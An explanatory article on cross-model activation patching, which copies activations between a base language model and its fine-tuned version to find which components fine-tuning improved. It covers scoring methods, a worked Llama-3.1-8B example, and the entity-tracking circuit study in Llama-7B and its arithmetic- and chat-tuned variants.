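# Patching fine-tuned activations into a base model to find where fine-tuning improved it

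## Base models, fine-tuned models and activation patching within one model

Cross-model activation patching is a method for finding which internal step of a language model improved when its developers trained it further. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a neural network's behaviour through its internal components and the computations they perform. The method compares two checkpoints (saved sets of weights), the base model and the fine-tuned model. Developers produce the fine-tuned model by training the base model further on a smaller and more specific body of text, such as arithmetic problems or conversations with users. Usually the base model has had only general pretraining on large amounts of text, but in some studies, such as *KV-Cache Patching* by Loos and Eberle (2026), it already follows instructions.

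Fine-tuning often raises a model's score on a task, but the score alone doesn't show what changed inside the model. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) studied a typical case, in which training on arithmetic had made a model better at tracking which object is in which box. They asked which step of that skill had improved. The model might now find the relevant word in the text more reliably, or it might find the word as before and make better use of it afterwards. The benchmark result would look the same either way, so distinguishing between them requires examining the intermediate computations and intervening on them.

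### Inside a transformer

The models are transformers, which split input text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and turn each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. A stack of layers then revises these vectors, and a final step, the unembedding, converts the vector at the last position into a prediction of the next token.

Layers revise a vector by adding to it. At any depth, the vector equals the original embedding of the token plus the outputs of all the layers so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel: it does no processing itself, and layers influence each other only through it. If z is the residual stream on arrival at a layer, the layer carries out two additions, which Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight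 Patching*, write in essentially this form:

z′ = z + Attention(Norm(z))

z″ = z′ + MLP(Norm(z′))

Norm rescales the vector, and attention and the MLP are the two parts of the layer. Because the layer adds its components' contributions together, an experimenter can patch one component by replacing its contribution without changing the other terms of the sum.

*KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026) points out that attention is the only operation through which one token's vector can affect another's. An attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel, each adding its own output to the residual stream. A head multiplies each token's residual stream vector by three learned matrices to get three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. It then takes the dot product of each position's query with the key at that position and at every earlier one. It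 excludes later positions because the model has to predict them. The head divides each product by the square root of the number of entries in a key and applies the softmax function, which turns the results into positive weights that sum to one. It uses these weights to average the values at the same positions. A fourth matrix, the output matrix, maps the average back to the width of the residual stream, and the head adds the result to the stream at the query's position.

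In the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", a head at the last position might put most of its weight on "Tower" and so carry information about the landmark to the position where the model predicts the city. The queries and keys determine where the information comes from, while the values and output matrix determine what the head moves. Elhage and colleagues stress that these two parts are separable, so fine-tuning could in principle improve either one alone. Researchers label heads by layer and number, so L21H3 is head 3 in layer 21.

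The MLP (multilayer perceptron, also called a feed-forward network) applies the same function to each position separately. It typically holds about two thirds of a transformer's parameters, according to *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues, 2026). Each of its units, called neurons, computes a single number from the residual stream, multiplies a fixed vector by that number, and adds the result back to the stream.

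All of these intermediate results, from the value of a single neuron to the whole residual stream, are called activations. Unlike weights, they change from one input to the next.

A model generates text one token at a time, and each new token needs the keys and values of all earlier tokens but none of their queries. Software therefore stores the keys and values in a key-value cache, or KV cache, instead of computing them again at every step. The model fills the cache for the whole prompt in a single pass (prefill) and then appends the new keys and values for each token it processes (decoding). Loos and Eberle's experiments rely on the fact that earlier tokens influence a later one only through these vectors. Many models save memory by letting several heads share one set of keys and values, so swapping a shared key alters every head in the group.

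At the end of the stack, the unembedding gives one number for each token in the vocabulary. These numbers are the logits, and a softmax turns them into probabilities. Patching experiments often compare only two of them, the logit of the right answer and that of a plausible wrong one:

logit difference = logit("Paris") − logit("Rome")

A logit difference of 2 means that the model gives "Paris" about 7.4 times the probability of "Rome", since the ratio of the two probabilities is e raised to the logit difference. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer this measure because the residual stream is a sum, so a component that adds something to it also adds a roughly fixed amount to the logit difference. In their example, a component that raises a logit by 2 may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.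 The logit difference can also rise when a patch merely damages the model and lowers the wrong answer's logit, so checking the two logits separately is useful.

### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

Full fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights and lets training adjust all of them. If Φ₀ stands for the base weights, the result is Φ₀ + ΔΦ, and ΔΦ contains as many numbers as Φ₀. For a large model this is expensive to train and to store. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced a cheaper alternative, low-rank adaptation, which freezes a weight matrix W₀ and learns only a correction to it, in the form of a product of two thin matrices:

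W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The number r, the rank, is much smaller than d and k. Loos and Eberle, for instance, use a rank of 32. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, that makes 262,144 trainable numbers against 16.8 million in the matrix itself, or about 1.6 percent. B starts out as all zeros, so at the beginning of training the model behaves exactly like its base. (In practice a constant factor scales BA; it changes nothing here.)

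Researchers choose which matrices receive a correction. Hu and colleagues adapted only attention matrices and kept the MLPs frozen, whereas Loos and Eberle adapted all linear modules. Even a frozen MLP can produce different activations after fine-tuning, because changes earlier in the model may alter the residual stream that reaches it.

The product BA has the same shape as W₀, so one can add the two together after training and run the model as usual. Full fine-tuning and LoRA therefore both leave a network with the same layers, heads, neurons and vector widths as its base, and only the values of the weights differ. For example, head L21H3 exists in both models and its output has the same number of entries in each, so an experimenter can copy that output across without any conversion. Experiments are still needed to determine whether the head does the same job in both models.

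### Patching within a single model

Activation patching in its usual form needs one model and two inputs. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, illustrate it with the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The Eiffel Tower prompt is the clean prompt, with the answer "Paris". The Colosseum prompt is the corrupted one, with the answer "Rome". The two should have the same number of tokens, so that each position in one has a counterpart in the other. The experiment then takes three runs:

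1. In the clean run, the model processes the Eiffel Tower prompt, and the experimenter saves the activations of interest, for example the output of every attention head.
2. In the corrupted run, the model processes the Colosseum prompt, and the experimenter records the logits of "Paris" and "Rome".
3. In the patched run, the model processes the Colosseum prompt again. At one chosen component the experimenter overwrites the activation with the one saved from the clean run, and the model carries on from there.

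Suppose the logit difference is +4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and +2 in the patched run. Zhang and Nanda divide the change from the corrupted run to the patched run by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs. The result is (2 + 4) / (4 + 4) = 0.75, so overwriting one activation restored three quarters of the preference for "Paris". A value of 0 means the patch did not change the logit difference, and a value of 1 means it fully restored the clean result. The experimenter repeats the patched run for each component to find where the difference between the two landmarks matters. Heimersheim and Nanda advise starting with the residual stream at each layer and position, then moving to finer units such as single heads.

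A high value needs careful interpretation because the saved activation reflects the computation of every earlier layer on the clean prompt. In the extreme case, overwriting the residual stream at all positions after any layer would make the patched run reproduce the clean output exactly, because the remaining layers have no other input.

The choice of prompts also determines which components patching finds. Heimersheim and Nanda compare several prompts to pair with "The Colosseum is in". Activations from "The Louvre is in" locate the components that deal with the landmark. Activations from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" would locate those that register the language of the prompt. The Italian prompt might not reveal the components that recall the city, since they could respond the same way to both prompts, and patching only detects components whose responses differ.

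Some earlier work used only one prompt and corrupted it by adding random noise to the vectors of its key tokens. Zhang and Nanda compared the two approaches on factual recall in GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model, patching several neighbouring MLP layers at a time. The peak effect was two to five times higher with noise than with a swapped landmark. They suspect that the noise puts the model into states that ordinary text never produces, and they recommend the swap. They acknowledge that their evidence for this explanation is tentative, but the difference held across different numbers of patched layers.

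### Denoising, noising and mean ablation

The three runs above are an example of denoising, in which the experimenter copies clean activations into the corrupted run to see which ones restore "Paris". If a patch succeeds, the copied activations were sufficient to restore the answer in that run. In noising, the experimenter instead inserts activations from the Colosseum run while the model processes "The Eiffel Tower is in", and checks whether "Paris" loses its lead. If it does, the original activations were necessary to keep the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a component can pass one test and fail the other.

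Ablation is less precise than patching because it removes a component's contribution without drawing on a matched second prompt. A transformer has no neutral "off" value for a component, so the experimenter has to choose a replacement for its output. The replacement can be zero, although *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that nothing makes zero a natural resting state for an activation. Mean ablation instead uses the component's average output over a set of inputs. This removes what is specific to the current prompt but keeps the average contribution, so the layers above are less likely to receive a vector unlike their normal inputs.

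The choice of replacement values matters more when more of the model is replaced. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) first identified the components on which a prediction depended and replaced only those. Zeros, means and values from a random other input gave results within seven points of each other. It then kept those components and replaced everything else. The prediction survived in 33 percent of cases with zeros and in 3 percent with values from other inputs. The higher figure for zeros is misleading, because zeros also removed the components that normally push against the answer. Researchers often use this second method to test a proposed circuit, meaning a set of components that together carry out a task, so a circuit's score is hard to interpret without knowing which replacement values were used.

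### From two inputs to two models

Cross-model activation patching follows the same procedure as the Eiffel Tower experiment but varies the model instead of the prompt. Prakash and colleagues run both checkpoints on the same text and copy the activation of a component in one model into the same component of the other. For example, the fine-tuned model's run on "The Eiffel Tower is in" can serve as the clean run, and the base model's run on the same prompt as the corrupted run. The copied activation then differs from the one it replaces only because fine-tuning changed the weights.

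## How a patch between two checkpoints is carried out and scored

A patch between two checkpoints has a donor, the model that supplies the activations, and a recipient, the model whose run receives them. A fine-tuned-to-base patch has the fine-tuned model as its donor and tests whether the copied activations are enough to produce the gain in the base model. A base-to-fine-tuned patch has the base model as its donor and tests whether the gain depends on the activations it replaces. Apart from the exchange of roles, the procedure is the same. For a fine-tuned-to-base patch it runs as follows:

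1. Split the prompt into tokens and give the same tokens to both models.
2. Run the fine-tuned model. Save the activation of interest, for example the output of head L21H3 at the last position, and record the model's output.
3. Run the base model without any intervention and record its output.
4. Run the base model again. When the computation reaches the chosen component and position, overwrite the activation there with the saved one.
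5. Let the base model compute everything that follows with its own weights, and record the output.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 for the other components and positions, and the whole procedure for other prompts.

Step 5 completes a hybrid run, a forward pass that mixes computation from both checkpoints. Sun and colleagues write it in do-notation. Let B be the base model, F the fine-tuned model, and z_c(x | F) the activation of component c when F processes the prompt x. The hybrid run is then

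B(x | do(z_c ← z_c(x | F)))

The do-operator comes from causal inference. It means that the experimenter sets z_c directly, overriding whatever normally determines it. Patching within a single model M has the same form, M(x_corrupted | do(z_c ← z_c(x_clean))), but there the two activations come from different prompts.

Both models must receive the same tokens, which requires care when the fine-tuned model is a chat assistant. Assistants usually receive text inside a chat template, which uses special tokens to mark where each speaker's turn begins and ends, and base models usually do not. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared each assistant with its base model on an identical plain prompt and treated comparisons across formats as confounded. The hardware also has to stay the same. Laubrock found that one unpatched model's scores differed by up to 0.10 nats (units of natural-log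 probability) between two types of graphics processor, and therefore compared patched runs only with unpatched runs from the same machine. A difference of that size could matter for components with small effects.

If the experimenter scores only the next token, one patched pass per prompt is enough. For longer answers, the experimenter must decide whether to patch only the prompt or every generated token as well. Patching the generated tokens requires keeping both models in memory, because the donor must process each token the hybrid run produces.

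A full search is expensive. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so testing every head on 100 prompts takes 102,400 patched runs. Sun and colleagues reduce the work with a linear approximation:

effect of patching c ≈ (gradient of the score with respect to z_c) · (z_c(x | F) − z_c(x | B))

The gradient measures how the base model's score responds to small changes in an activation. Multiplying it by the change the patch would make to that activation gives an estimate of the patch's effect on the score. One run of each model and one gradient calculation are enough to estimate the effect for every component, so only the components with the highest estimates need exact patches.

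### Which activation to copy

The choice of activation determines how much of the fine-tuned model's computation enters the patched run. For example, an attention head computes a weighted average of values, o, and multiplies it by an output matrix, W, before adding the result to the residual stream. Copying o from the fine-tuned model gives o_F W_B, because the base model still applies its own output matrix. Copying the head's full output gives o_F W_F. If fine-tuning mainly changed the output matrix, only the second patch would reveal the change.

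Copying only the value vectors transfers less, because the recipient model's own queries and keys still determine where the head attends. The patch therefore cannot transfer any improvement in where the head attends.

| Copied activation | What comes from the donor | What the recipient still computes |
|---|---|---|
| Value vectors | The content available to the head at each position | The attention weights, the output matrix, and all later layers |
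| Head output before the output matrix | The values and the attention weights, combined into an average | The output matrix, the other heads, the MLP, and all later layers |
| Head output after the output matrix | The finished vector that the head adds to the residual stream | The other heads, the MLP, and all later layers |
| MLP output | The finished vector that the MLP adds | The attention heads of the same layer and all later layers |
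| Residual stream at one position after layer k | Everything accumulated at that position | The other positions up to layer k, and all layers above k |
| Residual stream at all positions after layer k | The embedding and layers 1 to k | The layers above k and the unembedding |

A distinction like the one between o and oW also applies to single neurons. If an experimenter copies only a neuron's activation, the recipient model keeps its own vector for that neuron.

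Even the smallest of these patches includes the effects of the donor's earlier layers. *Multiple Streams of Relation Extraction* (2025) raises this as an objection to activation patching in general, because it makes it hard to tell whether a component extracts new information or passes on what an earlier component extracted. Copying weights instead of activations avoids this problem.

### Replacing the whole residual stream

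Overwriting the residual stream at all positions reproduces the clean output exactly within a single model, but not between two checkpoints, because the remaining layers then belong to a different model.

Split each model after layer k into a lower part, which includes the embedding, and an upper part, which includes the unembedding. The base model is then B(x) = B_up(B_low(x)), and the upper part has no access to the prompt except through the output of the lower part. Replacing that output at every position gives

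B(x | do(z ← F_low(x))) = B_up(F_low(x))

The term B_low has disappeared because the patch discarded everything the base model's lower layers computed. The result is the lower half of the fine-tuned model connected to the upper half of the base model, and one could build the same network by joining the two sets of weights.

Researchers call this construction model stitching, and Laubrock points out that it is a special case of patching between checkpoints. Stitching usually needs an adapter. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025), for example, learns a mapping from the residual stream of one language model to that of another, since two separately trained models have no reason to use the same directions for the same information. Laubrock passed the residual stream on unchanged because both checkpoints came from the same pretrained weights. (Whether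 the upper layers can use what they receive is a question that needs its own tests.)

The two ends of the range provide a simple check of the code. The stitched model should behave almost like the model that supplies all the layers when only the embedding comes from the other checkpoint, and almost like the other checkpoint when that checkpoint supplies everything except the final normalisation and output layer. Laubrock checked this using d′, which measures how well a model's answers separate two classes of text and is 0 at chance. In 15 of 16 cases, d′ was within 0.05 of the corresponding unstitched model's value, and the largest difference was 0.12.

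When an experimenter patches the full residual stream at each layer in turn, the base model's score has to move from about its own level at the bottom of the network to about the fine-tuned model's level at the top, wherever fine-tuning had its effect. A high score from patching after layer 30 of 32 therefore gives almost no information about layer 30 itself. The depth at which the score rises is the informative part of the curve.

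If a patch covers only some positions, the recipient's lower layers still influence the output, because the residual stream at the other positions is the recipient's own and its upper layers read from those positions through attention. Laubrock used this to test parts of the prompt separately, replacing the states at the text under judgment, at the instruction before it, at the question after it, or at the final position alone.

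### The recovery score

The recovery score is the ratio from the Eiffel Tower experiment, with the two models in place of the two prompts:

R = (patched − base) / (fine-tuned − base)

Each term is a result on the same measure, such as accuracy or a logit difference. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) defines the ratio for any donor and target that run on the same input, so a negative value means the patched run has moved away from the donor's result. When the base model is the donor and the fine-tuned model is the target, this general form equals 1 − R, the share of the gain that the patch removes.

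Dividing by the gap makes results comparable across tasks, but it also magnifies noise when the gap is small. If two checkpoints differ by 0.1 logits, a stray change of 0.05 counts as 50 percent recovery. Kulumba, Vimont and colleagues (2026) had this problem in *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?*, where they patched within single models that judge whether two texts have the same author. Some of their models gave very similar scores to right and wrong candidates, so tiny changes produced very large percentages. For their main results, they instead counted how often the patched model ranked the right candidate above the wrong one.

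The order of averaging matters for the same reason. Sun and colleagues calculate a ratio for each prompt and then average the ratios. *Reason to Rote* (2025), which copies MLP activations between checkpoints from before and after memorisation, averages the logits over all prompts and then divides once. Suppose two prompts have gaps of 8 and 0.1 logits, and a patch changes them by +2 and −0.2. The separate ratios are 0.25 and −2, which average to about −0.88. Averaging first gives 1.8/8.1, or 0.22. The 0.22 describes the patch's effect better, because the second prompt had almost no gap to recover. Some prompts may even have a negative gap because the base model happens to do better on them, and a helpful patch then gets a negative ratio.

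Scores above 1 or below 0 can also be genuine. As Laubrock notes, they mean that the hybrid run lies outside the range of the two checkpoints. This can happen when fine-tuning changes some components in ways that work against the right answer. Suppose it adds 6 logits in favour of the answer through one head and subtracts 2 through another, for a total gain of 4. Copying only the first head gives a recovery of 1.5, and copying only the second gives −0.5. Heimersheim and Nanda describe the same problem within single models, where a set of components can appear to recover everything because it leaves out the ones with negative effects. They call this problem unsolved. A patch may also push the score below the base model's because the recipient model cannot use the copied activations.

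In the example with the two heads, the scores add up to 1. Often they do not, for several reasons:

- If one head feeds another, the copied output of the later head already contains part of the earlier head's improvement. Patching each separately counts that part twice.
- If two changes work only in combination, each may score close to 0 alone although together they restore the whole gain. Zhang and Nanda observed an effect of this kind within GPT-2 XL, where patching several neighbouring MLP layers together gave a peak 1.40 to 1.75 times as high as the sum of the single-layer effects.
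- Later components may compensate. Heimersheim and Nanda cite work in which backup components made up for about 70 percent of what the removal of another component had cost.

Single-component scores are useful for ranking candidates, but they don't show how much of the total gain each component contributes. To measure a group's combined effect, the experimenter has to patch all its components at once.

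### What to measure

Accuracy is the easiest measure to interpret, because it is often what developers wanted to improve. Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered 36.3 percent of 1,074 questions such as "What month is four months after June?", and training a LoRA raised this to 71.9 percent. The model encodes the numbers in these questions partly as positions on circles, and the LoRA had made the circles more regular. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) used accuracy to test the obvious explanation, that the more regular circles caused the improvement.

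To test whether the cleaner circles accounted for the gain, Todd and colleagues copied only the coordinates that describe the circles, a 14-dimensional part of the activation, from the fine-tuned model into the base model. Accuracy rose to 37.3 percent, a recovery of about 0.03, and copying a random part of the same size had just as little effect. Copying the 16 directions along which the two models' activations differed most recovered most of the gain, so a patch of about this size could have worked. The cleaner circles were evidently not sufficient on their own, although they may contribute in combination with other changes.

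Accuracy is less suitable for an initial search. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that when many components contribute, one may change no answers by itself and so appear useless, while another may appear solely responsible because it happens to raise the right answer just above a wrong one. They recommend a continuous measure such as the logit difference for exploring, and consider accuracy well suited to confirming a result.

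A patch can raise the logit difference merely by damaging the model, so *Test, then Route* (2026), a study of how models follow conditional rules in a prompt, reports two measures. The first is a recovery score based on the logit difference. The second is how often the patch flips the answer, counting a flip only if the two candidate answers together still have at least 30 percent of the probability. This threshold excludes patches that leave the model predicting unrelated words.

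Some researchers compare the entire next-token distribution instead of two logits. This detects changes that the two logits would miss, but it can give the highest scores to different components. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) explains that a small shift can flip the answer when two candidates are nearly tied, while a much larger shift elsewhere may leave the answer unchanged.

None of these measures fits open-ended behaviour very well, because an answer can follow an instruction or give dangerous advice in many wordings. Sun and colleagues use instructions that a program can check, such as writing only in capital letters. For their patching scores, they also measure how closely an internal state in the base model points in a direction associated with the instruction after patching. This is convenient for locating components, but it does not directly measure the text a user would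 see.

The alternative is to let the patched model write and have a person or another language model judge the result. In one experiment, the base model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and the fine-tuned model was a copy trained to give bad medical advice. Copying 17 heads from the base model into the fine-tuned one produced 27 safe answers to 36 questions, according to a language model that was not told which system had written them. The unpatched fine-tuned model gave 3 safe answers and the base model 30, so the patch closed 89 percent of the gap. On multiple-choice questions, however, the patched model favoured the safe option by only 14.2 logits, against 25.6 for the base model. The multiple-choice result alone would have made the patch look much less effective than it was in written answers. But judging text takes far more work per patch, and with only 36 questions, a single answer changes the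 share judged safe by almost 3 percentage points.

### A worked example with Llama-3.1-8B

In a small experiment, the prompt asks the model to rephrase the adjectives in "The quick fox jumps over the dog" and ends with the first word of the answer, "The". A model that follows the instruction should continue with a word such as "swift", whereas one that copies the sentence will write "quick", so the score is logit("swift") − logit("quick").

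The average over the prompts was −1.02 for the base model, Llama-3.1-8B, and 7.37 for its fine-tuned version, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The negative average means that the base model tends to repeat the original adjective. The gap that a patch could close is 7.37 + 1.02 = 8.39 logits.

The experimenter copied the output of one head at a time from the Instruct model into the base model. Head L30H31 had the highest recovery score, 0.2, or 0.2 × 8.39 ≈ 1.68 logits. Patching it moves the base model's logit difference from −1.02 to about +0.66, which makes "swift" more likely than "quick". The next heads, L13H23 and L16H29, scored 0.06 each, and L13H15, L22H30 and L13H22 scored 0.04. A score of 0.06 moves the logit difference only to about −0.52, so "quick" remains more likely. If the experiment had counted only how often "swift" beat "quick", L30H31 might well have looked like the only head that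 mattered.

This head seems to lower the logit of a word that it finds earlier in the prompt. It places 37 percent of its attention on "quick" in the base model and 85 percent in the Instruct model. Its direct contribution to the logit difference, measured inside each intact model, also rises from 2.13 to 5.7 logits after fine-tuning. That increase of 3.57 is more than twice the 1.68 that the patch recovered. The patch may have recovered less because it copies the head's output into the base model, which applies its own final normalisation and unembedding, and whose last layer can cancel part of the change.

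The experimenter also patched value vectors and found scores of about 0.1 for heads 20 to 23 in layer 13, higher than the scores for their outputs. These four heads share a single set of values, so patching the values probably changed all four at once, while each output patch changed only one. The higher scores may mean that the base model's attention weights in these heads suit the task better than the Instruct model's, but a fairer comparison would be with a patch of all four outputs together.

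The scores of the six best heads sum to 0.44, but the experimenter did not patch these heads together, so their joint effect is unknown. The MLP in the last layer also appeared important, but the experimenter did not analyse it in detail. The prompts all had the same structure and omitted the chat template that the Instruct model normally receives. The experiment gives a reasonable list of heads to examine further, and one of them is clearly the strongest candidate.

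### A sweep over whole layers

Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment Is Localized*, patched entire layers instead of single heads. The two models were Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers, and its Instruct version. The test material consisted of 80 pairs of responses from an Anthropic dataset on helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. In each pair, human annotators had preferred one response, y⁺, to the other, y⁻. The models did not write anything themselves, since the measure was the probability they assigned to the existing responses:

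margin = log p(y⁺ | x) − log p(y⁻ | x)

For each layer, Chaudhury replaced the base model's hidden states with those of the Instruct model and recorded the change in the margin. The increase peaked near layer 8, and the early and late layers had little effect. When Chaudhury blended the two models' activations, the margin increased more as the Instruct model's share grew. Patching the base model's activations into the Instruct model changed the margin little. Chaudhury concludes that training on human preferences acts through a narrow band of middle layers.

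The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than it appears, mainly because Chaudhury does not state which token positions the patch replaced. If it replaced all of them, each hybrid was a stitched model, and a patch after the last layer should have given the base model nearly the Instruct model's margin. Patching late layers could then have little effect only if the two models' margins were already similar. In that case, the hybrid patched near layer 8, where the effect peaks, would have a higher margin than either model, and the peak would not locate a difference between them.

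If the patch replaced only the end of the prompt, the late layers would have little effect simply because few layers remain after them to carry the change to other positions. A state copied in after the last layer can influence the first token of the response, but no later layer remains to carry it to the following tokens. The curve would then reflect how information travels between positions as much as where fine-tuning made a difference. The unpatched margins would help to choose between these explanations, but Chaudhury reports raw changes in the margin and no recovery scores.

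The supporting analyses are inconclusive. Chaudhury fitted a sparse regression that predicts the patching effect from the distance between the two models' activations at each layer. Only layer 8 kept a non-zero coefficient, but it was negative (−0.18), so a greater distance went with a smaller effect. Sparse regressions also tend to keep one of several correlated predictors and drop the others, and neighbouring layers are usually highly correlated. In another test, activations from the preferred response raised the margin and activations from the rejected response lowered it. Activations carry information about the words that produced them, so this could happen even if the models did not differ in alignment.

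It is also unclear how the Instruct model was trained. Chaudhury describes it as the product of supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, but labels it in a figure as the product of direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. However the model was trained, the patch transfers the effects of everything that differs between the two checkpoints, so the peak cannot be attributed to preference training in particular. For this pair of models, the sweep gives a reason to search the middle layers more closely, with the patched positions specified and the unpatched margins reported.

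## Entity tracking in Llama-7B and its arithmetic- and chat-tuned versions

Prakash and colleagues introduced cross-model activation patching to find out why arithmetic training had made Llama-7B better at tracking which object is in which box. They first identified the attention heads that Llama-7B uses for the box task and tested what information those heads carry. They could then patch whole groups of heads whose role they knew and link any gain in accuracy to a specific step of the task.

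### The task and the four models

Each prompt describes seven boxes and then asks about one of them, as in this example:

> The cup is in Box R, the hat is in Box C, the map is in Box W, the bell is in Box F, the coat is in Box J, the leaf is in Box P, the brick is in Box T. Box F contains the

The right continuation is "bell". The labels are random letters and every object is a single token, so one next-token prediction is enough to score the answer. Guessing among the seven objects would give an accuracy of 0.14.

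The prompts are a simplified version of a dataset that Kim and Schuster published in 2023. Prakash and colleagues left out the operations that move objects between boxes, so the model only has to look up a fact, not track changes. They also put the object before the box label in each description, which prevents a shortcut available in the original dataset. There, a description such as "Box F contains the bell" begins with the same words as the question, so a model could find the earlier match and copy the next word.

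They compared four models on 500 prompts:

- Llama-7B, the base model, had an accuracy of 0.66.
- Vicuna-7B, a version trained on conversations that chatbot users had shared, reached 0.67.
- Goat-7B, a version trained on arithmetic with LoRA, reached 0.82.
- FLoat-7B, which Prakash and colleagues made by full fine-tuning on Goat's data, also reached 0.82.

With 500 prompts, each accuracy has a standard error of about 0.02, so chance could explain the difference between Llama and Vicuna but not the gain of 0.16 from arithmetic training.

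The gain, however, depends heavily on the form of the task. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal, 2024) tested Llama-7B and FLoat-7B on the original version, in which up to twelve operations follow the descriptions and the model must list the contents of every box. When at least one operation had affected a box, Llama-7B was right 4.3 percent of the time and FLoat-7B 5.9 percent. Neither did better than a baseline that picked at random from the objects mentioned with that box. When no operation had affected the box, which comes closest to the simplified task, Llama-7B was right 97.9 percent of the time and FLoat-7B 89.3 percent.

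Kim and colleagues point out that their figures need not match the earlier ones because the tasks differ. Their prompts included two worked examples, and a model could answer correctly about unchanged boxes just by copying from the initial description, which probably explains why Llama-7B did so well on those boxes. The gain from arithmetic training therefore seems specific to prompts like the simplified ones, where the question and the description use different word orders. This is a narrower skill than the name "entity tracking" suggests, but patching can still be used to study it because the method needs only a set of prompts on which two models differ.

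### Finding the circuit in Llama-7B

To find the circuit, Prakash and colleagues used path patching, which replaces what one component sends to one particular later component and leaves its other effects alone. For each of 300 prompts they wrote a second prompt with random objects, labels and question, and took the replacement activations from the model's run on it. They scored every path by the relative change in the probability p of the right answer:

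score = (p_patched − p_original) / p_original

Suppose that replacing a head's direct contribution to the output lowers the probability of "bell" from 0.60 to 0.45. The score is then −0.25. The search started at the output and worked backwards. It first collected the heads whose direct effect on the output had the most negative scores, then the heads that most affected those heads, and so on, until there were four groups. In the order in which information flows, they do the following in the example prompt:

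1. Structure Reader heads act at the first "F", in "the bell is in Box F". They attend to the tokens of that description and collect information about it.
2. Position Detector heads act at the second "F", in the question. They attend back to the first "F" and bring the collected information forward.
3. Position Transmitter heads act at the last token, "the". They attend to the second "F" and bring the information to the position where the model makes its prediction.
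4. Value Fetcher heads also act at the last token. The transmitted information enters their queries and directs their attention to "bell", and they add what they find there to the residual stream.

Information about the object moves directly from the position of "bell" to the last token. The information that passes through the two label positions only helps the Value Fetchers find it. A second experiment supports this. Prakash and colleagues blocked the last token's attention to one earlier position in all layers, then lifted the block one layer at a time. The model needed access to the question's label in its early layers and to the correct object in its later ones. Blocking a randomly chosen position did not hurt performance.

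Path patching ranks heads but gives no natural point at which to stop adding them. They initially included 90 and then removed those that contributed little. Testing this is awkward in a large group, because the remaining heads can cover for a missing one. They therefore removed up to 30 percent of a head's group along with it and measured how much worse the circuit did than when they removed only the others. If the head made a difference of less than 1 percent, they dropped it. The final circuit has 72 members:

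| Group | Position | Members | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure Reader | First mention of the label | 5 | 8 to 12 |
| Position Detector | Label in the question | 20 | 1 to 13 |
| Position Transmitter | Last token | 7 | 11 to 19 |
| Value Fetcher | Last token | 40 | 14 to 29 |

Each member is a head at a particular position, and a head can appear more than once. L11H23, for example, belongs to every group except the Value Fetchers. The circuit's lists contain 67 different heads, out of 1,024 in the model (32 layers of 32 heads, according to FLoat-7B's configuration file, *float-7b / config.json*).

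The four-step account simplifies what these heads do. Eight of the 20 Position Detectors sit in layer 8 or below, and no Structure Reader sits below layer 8. Heads in the same layer work in parallel, so those eight must get their information from somewhere other than the Structure Readers. This may be why the Structure Readers matter least. When Prakash and colleagues removed them from the full model, accuracy fell only from 0.66 to 0.58, whereas removing the Position Detectors reduced it to 0.04.

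Removing the Value Fetchers reduced accuracy to 0.19 in the full model and to 0 in the isolated circuit. Llama-7B must therefore have heads outside the circuit that can do some of the same work. Some may be backup heads, which become active only when the usual ones are missing. The circuit matches the model's performance under normal conditions, but it does not include every head that can help with the task.

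### What the groups carry

The attention patterns show which tokens the heads attend to, but not what information they pass on. To identify that information, Prakash and colleagues used Desiderata-based Component Masking, which Davies and colleagues introduced in 2023. This method patches activations between two prompts within a single model. The experimenter designs the prompts so that each kind of information would lead to a different answer.

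In a shortened example with three boxes, the original prompt puts a document in Box X, a pot in Box Y and a cross in Box Z, and asks about Box X. The alternate prompt puts a book in Box A, a cup in Box B and a computer in Box C. The experimenter copies head outputs from the alternate run into the original run and checks the prediction:

| Alternate prompt asks about | Predicted word | What the copied outputs carry |
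|---|---|---|
| Box B | "cup" | The object, since "cup" appears only in the alternate prompt |
| Box Y | "pot" | The label, since only the original prompt has an object in Box Y |
| Box C | "cross" | The position, since the cross and the computer are both third |

Trying every combination of heads would take far too long. The method instead trains a mask with one number W per head, which ends up as 1 if the head keeps its own output and 0 if the patch replaces it. Training minimises

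−logit(target) + 0.01 × Σ(1 − W)

The first term rewards the mask for producing the predicted word in the table, and the second penalises each head it patches. Because the mask covers a whole group at once, it can also find heads that have an effect only in combination. Prakash and colleagues trained a separate mask on 1,000 examples for each group and kind of information.

All 40 Value Fetchers carried the object. Five of the seven Position Transmitters and 14 of the 20 Position Detectors carried its position. None of the tests showed a clear role for the Structure Readers, which are named only for their attention pattern. The researchers then patched the selected heads on new prompts in all four models, and the groups had the same roles in each. The Value Fetchers transferred the object more reliably in the fine-tuned models than in Llama-7B, by as much as 20 percent in Goat. The position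 heads did about as well in Vicuna and Goat as in Llama-7B, and better in FLoat.

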